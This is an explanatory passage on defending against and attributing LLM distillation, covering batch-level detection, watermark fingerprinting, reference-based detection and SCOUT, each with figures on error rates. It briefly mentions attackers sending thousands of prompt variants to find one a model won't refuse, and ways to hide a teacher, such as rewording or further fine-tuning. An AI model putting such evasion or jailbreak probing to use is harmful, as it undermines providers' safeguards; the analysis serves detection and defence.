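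A defence would do lasting harm only if it kept the success rate close to zero or taught habits that reinforcement learning can't correct. A milder defence mainly makes the competitor spend more on reinforcement learning, which could still matter where attempts are slow and expensive, as in long coding tasks.

Javaheri and colleagues haven't shown this for large models or outside mathematics. Their summary experiment on Qwen2.5 students gave the same results with real traces, expanded summaries or no distillation. The closest thing to a response is OpenAI's own experiment, in which the gap between full traces and summaries remained after light reinforcement learning.

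### Looking at many requests together

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any general defence applied to one reply at a time can succeed. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and a competitor can train on the same steps. If the provider omits some, the competitor can have a model fill them in, but the mathematician has to do it by hand. They also doubt that hiding subtle patterns in the wording would work, because rewording tends to destroy them. They make an exception for refusing to answer questions on a whole subject. Claude Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity questions reportedly defeated one attempt at distillation, and most customers don't need those answers.

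One recommended approach is a batch-level defence, which judges many related requests together. Suppose a distiller is only 5% more likely than an ordinary customer to send each request. One request is very weak evidence, but 200 independent ones would multiply the odds that the sender is a distiller by $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If the distiller spreads them over 100 accounts, each account sends two, and the odds for each account rise by only about 10%. The provider therefore has to work out which accounts belong together before it can combine the evidence. The real figure would also be much lower than 17,000, because requests from one customer aren't independent. A physics teacher, for example, may send hundreds of similar questions.

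A batch-level defence could also catch competitors that use the teacher to grade their student's attempts, which altering traces does not prevent. It could catch people who send thousands of variations of a prompt to find one that the model won't refuse. In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues thought that providers were recognising such patterns only in hindsight. Anthropic has since reported closing some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack.

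Batch-level defences could also make altered traces more useful. Much of Libon and colleagues' recovery came from asking the same questions again. A provider could notice or limit this if it knew the accounts were connected, but it couldn't do anything about the cleaning, reweighting and reinforcement learning, which take place on the competitor's own computers.

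## Finding out which model was the teacher

Distillation attribution means inferring from a model's behaviour which teacher it learned from. A provider can't observe a competitor's training, but it can query the competitor's model once it is on sale. Account records, such as those behind Anthropic's accusations, can show who sent requests to the provider's model, but not whether anyone trained a model on the replies.

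### Models that give another model's name

The best-known sign of distillation is a model that says another company made it. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models did this. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, and some named more than one. In *STEMMA* (2026), most models that got their maker wrong named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A student can learn its teacher's name from the teacher's replies, and *Just Ask* suggests that text from the leading laboratories dominates fine-tuning data. But a model can also learn that name from ordinary web pages, because the chatbot gives its name in many of the conversations people post online. Unless a developer trains its model to give its own name, the model gives whatever name its training text makes likely. This may be why Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin, a case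 listed in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024).

The wording of the question also matters. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes asking models which version of Claude they were. A version of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both showed confusion about their identity, but the question assumed they were Claude.

A correct name is also weak evidence that a model wasn't distilled. A developer can delete the teacher's name from the training data and add some examples with the student's name, so checking the name mostly catches careless distillers.

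### Marks planted in advance

A provider can hide a mark in its model's text and later look for it in other models. In a common kind of watermark, a program combines the last few tokens with a secret key before the teacher writes each new token. It uses the result to label part of the vocabulary, often half, as "green" and makes those tokens slightly more likely. The green set keeps changing, so a reader sees nothing odd, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* that a student trained on such text picks up a weaker version of the same preference.

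To test a suspect, the provider gives it many pieces of text and checks whether the next token it writes is green. An unrelated model should write a green token about half the time. If the suspect does so for a share $g$ of $n$ pieces, the probability that an unrelated model would score at least as high is no more than

$$p = e^{-2n(g - 0.5)^2}.$$

If 52% of 1,000 tokens are green, this limit is 0.45, which is too high to count as evidence. If 52% of 10,000 tokens are green, it is 0.0003. The provider can therefore detect even a faint mark if it can ask enough questions.

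The drawback is that an ordinary watermark favours all green tokens equally, including those that make no sense in context. Xu and colleagues instead adapt antidistillation sampling, which was designed to harm students, so that it teaches them the mark. As before, a small proxy model stands in for the unknown student. If the proxy gives token $v$ a probability $q_v$, and all green tokens together a probability $L$, the method changes the teacher's score for $v$ in proportion to

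$$\Delta(v) = \begin{cases} q_v(1 - L) & \text{if } v \text{ is green} \\ -q_v L & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the proxy gives "So" a probability of 0.6, "Thus" 0.3 and "Hence" 0.1, and that "So" and "Hence" are green. $L$ is then 0.7, and the changes are +0.18 for "So", −0.21 for "Thus" and +0.03 for "Hence". An ordinary watermark would raise "So" and "Hence" equally. A green word with almost no probability under the proxy gets almost no increase, which helps keep nonsense out of the text.

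Xu and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model as the teacher, a Llama student and a Qwen proxy. They ran 100 trials with marked text and 100 without, and examined only the text the students wrote. Their method detected 55% of the students trained on marked text, with no false positives. An ordinary watermark that left the teacher about equally accurate detected 24%.

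The teacher was much less accurate with the mark in place. It answered 67% of the problems correctly, while the same model scored 87% without any defence in Allouah and colleagues' experiments. The two studies scored answers differently, but few providers would accept a loss close to that for all their customers. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the replies to suspicious requests. A competitor's training data would then probably also contain unmarked text, and the evidence in Xu and colleagues' tests became weaker as the share of marked text fell. Those tests also used the questions the students had trained on, with newly generated answers. A provider that has kept a distiller's requests could use them in the same way, but an outside auditor couldn't.

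A developer can weaken the watermark by mixing in other data or by having another model reword the text, because each green list depends on the exact tokens before it. As Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, the provider also has to add the watermark before releasing the teacher, so the watermark doesn't help with text that a competitor has already collected.

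### Comparison with an earlier checkpoint

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify the teacher without planted evidence. The researchers compare the suspect model with an earlier checkpoint, a version of the same model or a close relative saved before the suspected distillation. Each candidate teacher answers the same questions, and the researchers measure how well the suspect and the checkpoint predict each candidate's text. The most likely teacher is the candidate whose text shows the largest improvement in prediction from the checkpoint to the suspect.

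| Source of the text | Checkpoint's average loss | Suspect's average loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Candidate B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The suspect predicts candidate B's text better than candidate A's, but so did the checkpoint, probably because B writes simple, predictable sentences. The suspect's improvement over the checkpoint is larger on A's text, which suggests that A was the teacher.

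The researchers tested this method on 19 students they had trained themselves, with four candidate teachers, and it identified the right teacher every time. When they used the suspect's loss alone, without the checkpoint, they identified only two. In a separate test, the signal appeared after the student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's replies. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven released models known to have trained on its output. But when the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method failed on all seven.

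One candidate always comes first, even if none of them was the teacher, so the researchers added a test of whether the evidence is strong enough to name a teacher. They calculate the leading candidate's average lead over the runner-up on about 200 questions. This lead has to be significantly larger than a threshold set using other student models whose teachers are known. A threshold of zero would be too lenient, because with 200 questions even a trivial lead can be statistically significant. They also multiply the p-value by the number of rival candidates, since the best of several will often be ahead by luck. Finally, the result has to be significant on two separate sets of questions, with the same candidate leading on both.

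Under these rules, the method detected 13 of the 19 students. It found all 12 whose teachers were reasoning models, but only one of the seven taught by Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write long traces. The researchers then removed the true teacher from the list to see whether the method would identify another model as the teacher. It never did when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, but it did for 5 of the 19 when they had used only students of different teachers. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar teacher would also have only students of different teachers to set the threshold with.

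Rawat and colleagues also examined three released models whose training data isn't public. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, had moved closest to DeepSeek-R1 since its preview version. This fits the release dates, because DeepSeek-R1 came out between the preview and the final model. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview were the leading candidates for OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the only earlier OpenAI model available for comparison was GPT-2 XL, which is far too old to be a reliable checkpoint.

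The researchers found a further sign of o1 in DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusually many special characters, such as typographic symbols outside the basic English set. The researchers replaced these characters in o1's text with plain codes and measured how much harder the text became for a student to predict, relative to its checkpoint. The loss rose by 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for students known to have trained on o1's text and at most 0.04 for unrelated models.

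That figure is so much larger than the one for real students of o1 that something else probably contributed. The checkpoint was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model, and DeepSeek may have trained R1 on far more text with mathematical symbols. The researchers call their findings on all three models preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

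A developer can block this method by keeping its earlier checkpoints and token probabilities private, as most companies that sell closed models do. Giving the teacher unusual instructions about style also helps to hide it. In one such test, the method identified the teacher for only two of four students, and for three when the researchers first showed the models examples of the student's writing. Rawat and colleagues don't know which model the method would identify if one wrote the training text and another reworded it.

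### Recurring sentence patterns

SCOUT, the method in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), uses only text, so it works even if the developer has released no checkpoint. It replaces each word with its part of speech, so "Let me check" and "Let me try" both become verb, pronoun, verb. It then counts sequences of three to five of these labels in the first 2,000 characters of each reply, and averages the counts over 200 questions to get a profile of each candidate teacher. Finally, it drops the 15% of sequences that differ least between candidates.

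The remaining patterns are often easy to recognise. Llama-3.3-70B divides its solutions into sections with numbered headings, Qwen3-8B keeps writing "let me", and gpt-oss-120b leaves out articles and subjects, as in "Need third".

SCOUT also corrects for candidates that write in a generic style and therefore resemble everyone. If $D(S, T)$ is the average distance between the suspect's replies and candidate $T$'s profile, $\mu_T$ is the average distance of the other candidates from that profile, and $\sigma_T$ is the spread of those distances, the score is

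$$Z(S, T) = \frac{D(S, T) - \mu_T}{\sigma_T}.$$

Suppose the suspect model is at a distance of 0.30 from candidate A and 0.35 from candidate B. The other candidates average 0.32 from A, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.55 from B, with a spread of 0.10. The suspect scores −0.4 for A and −2.0 for B. It is closer to A than to B, but so are the other candidates on average, and its closeness to B is much more unusual. SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest score, but abstains if the next lowest score is too close to it.

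On newly distilled students with known teachers, SCOUT identified the teacher for 18 of 19 in mathematics and 15 of 19 in conversation. When Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list, SCOUT abstained every time. They also reran the reference-based method on the mathematics students. It detected 11 of 19 and flagged a wrong model for 3 or 10, depending on the threshold. These results are worse than those Rawat and colleagues reported.

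Jang and colleagues tested whether the patterns survive further training, using twelve released models that various groups had built from two of DeepSeek's distilled students. Ten had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any new text from DeepSeek-R1. SCOUT picked DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher from ten candidates for all twelve models, both on mathematics and in conversation.

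They then followed thirteen public series of checkpoints, covering five teachers. Some of these models had gone through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of replies with one marked as better. The resemblance to the teacher appeared during distillation and remained at every later checkpoint. Reinforcement learning can repair much of the harm done by altered traces, but it evidently leaves the teacher's sentence patterns in place.

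In the test on the twelve released models, SCOUT had to choose a candidate and DeepSeek-R1 was always on the list, so the test didn't measure false accusations after further training. SCOUT is also sensitive to how many patterns it drops. When Jang and colleagues dropped 25% instead of 15%, it recognised only one of the twelve models on one set of conversation questions. At that setting, in the mathematics test with the true teacher removed, it named a wrong model as the teacher of 13 or all 19 of the students, depending on the threshold. Results were stable between 10% and 15%, but an auditor with a different list of candidates couldn't be sure that the same range would work.

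Further fine-tuning on another model's replies hides the original teacher. After about 80 such replies, SCOUT identified the new teacher instead for 29 of 36 students, and after 200 it did so for all of them. In a similar experiment with 1,000 replies, SCOUT identified the original teacher no more often than chance, even when the new one was removed from the list. Switching to a weaker teacher lowered the students' mathematics scores by 10 to 14 points, but switching to one at least as strong raised them. A developer that regularly moves to better teachers would therefore hide the earlier ones unintentionally.

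No analysis of a model's replies can always identify its teacher. Suppose an auditor has to decide between two equally likely training histories, and let $d$ measure how much the resulting models' replies differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Whatever method the auditor uses, the probability of choosing correctly is at most $(1 + d)/2$, which is 60% when $d = 0.2$.

### Teachers that resemble one another

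All of these tests become less reliable when the candidates have learned from each other, as many current models have. Jang and colleagues tested seven models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, first with ten candidates and then after adding six that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1. SCOUT's correct answers fell from seven to one. The reference-based method still got six right, because the checkpoint showed what had changed. The result for gpt-oss may reflect the same problem. Rawat and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview had themselves learned from o1, which would make them look like teachers of any model trained on o1's output.

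Two models can also resemble each other because they started from the same base model. Huang and colleagues found that existing methods for identifying copied models can confuse image-and-text models built on the same language model. But the teacher's style can outweigh the base model's. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes a method that attributed two students of GPT models to the GPT family, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. The paper also reports which family other released models resemble most, but nobody has confirmed that those models were distilled.

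A student may have several teachers. Dream-7B learned from replies by both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Jang and colleagues found that it had become more like both. SCOUT still returns only one candidate, and Rawat and colleagues assume there was at most one teacher. A large company's training data probably contains text from its own models, several rivals' models and the web, so naming a single teacher could be correct but misleading.

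Hidden reasoning makes it harder for outsiders to identify the teacher. Liu and colleagues' sentence tracing needs the teacher's token probabilities, and the reference-based method failed when it had only DeepSeek-R1's answers. Anthropic or OpenAI could run such a test with its own models' full traces, but everyone else would have to trust the accuser's result. The test that gave Kimi K3 a few words of Claude's reasoning avoided this problem by using recovered text.

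### From a test result to an accusation

The table gives each method's results on students with known teachers. A false accusation means naming a teacher for a student that hadn't learned from any candidate on the list. For fingerprinting, it means the student hadn't learned from marked text.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Students detected | False accusations | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
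| Antidistillation fingerprinting | Control of the teacher in advance, and the suspect's text | 55 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Unmarked data, rewording |
| Reference-based detection | Token probabilities from the suspect and an earlier checkpoint, and the candidates' text | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19, or 5 of 19 with an unfamiliar teacher | Private checkpoints, unusual instructions |
| SCOUT | Text from the suspect and the candidates | 18 of 19 in mathematics, 15 of 19 in conversation | 0 of 19 in each | Later fine-tuning on another model, closely related candidates |

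Most of a method's accusations can be wrong even if it rarely flags a model that didn't learn from the teacher. Suppose 10 of 1,000 released models learned from a certain teacher, and an auditor tests all 1,000 with a method that detects 55% of real students and wrongly flags 1% of other models. It would flag five or six real students and about ten other models, so only about 36% of its accusations would be correct.

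Now suppose the auditor tests a single company, and account records already indicate a 50% chance that it distilled the teacher. A positive result from the same method raises the probability to 98%. Such tests are therefore much more useful for checking a suspicion based on other evidence than for searching every model on the market.

The true error rates could also be higher than the table suggests. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as 3% after zero false accusations in 100 trials, and as high as 15% after zero in 19. At 3%, only about 16% of the accusations in the search through 1,000 models would be correct. Very small p-values don't remove this uncertainty. Many of Rawat and colleagues' p-values are below $10^{-20}$, which practically rules out a lucky choice of questions, but both models could still have learned from a common source.

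### Copying, permission and benefit

A convincing result would show that a model had trained on text from a particular teacher or a closely related model, but not how the developer got the text. The developer may have queried the teacher through thousands of false accounts, bought transcripts from a data vendor or downloaded someone else's public dataset. If the text came from ordinary web pages, the developer may not even have known that a model wrote it.

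Permission to distil a model depends on licences, contracts and terms of service, which can't be detected in the student's output. A student of gpt-oss could test positive for an OpenAI teacher even though OpenAI's licence allows this use. Jang and colleagues warn that an attribution isn't conclusive evidence of a model's training history and that investigators should weigh it alongside independent evidence. They add that a negative result doesn't show that a developer never used the teacher.

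These tests also don't measure how much the student gained. In Rawat and colleagues' experiment, 32 replies were enough to reveal the teacher, far too few to teach a model much mathematics. A model trained on a few dozen of Claude's replies could therefore test positive despite gaining almost nothing. A model could also test negative after learning to reason from a million of Claude's traces, if its developer finished the training with text from a different model.
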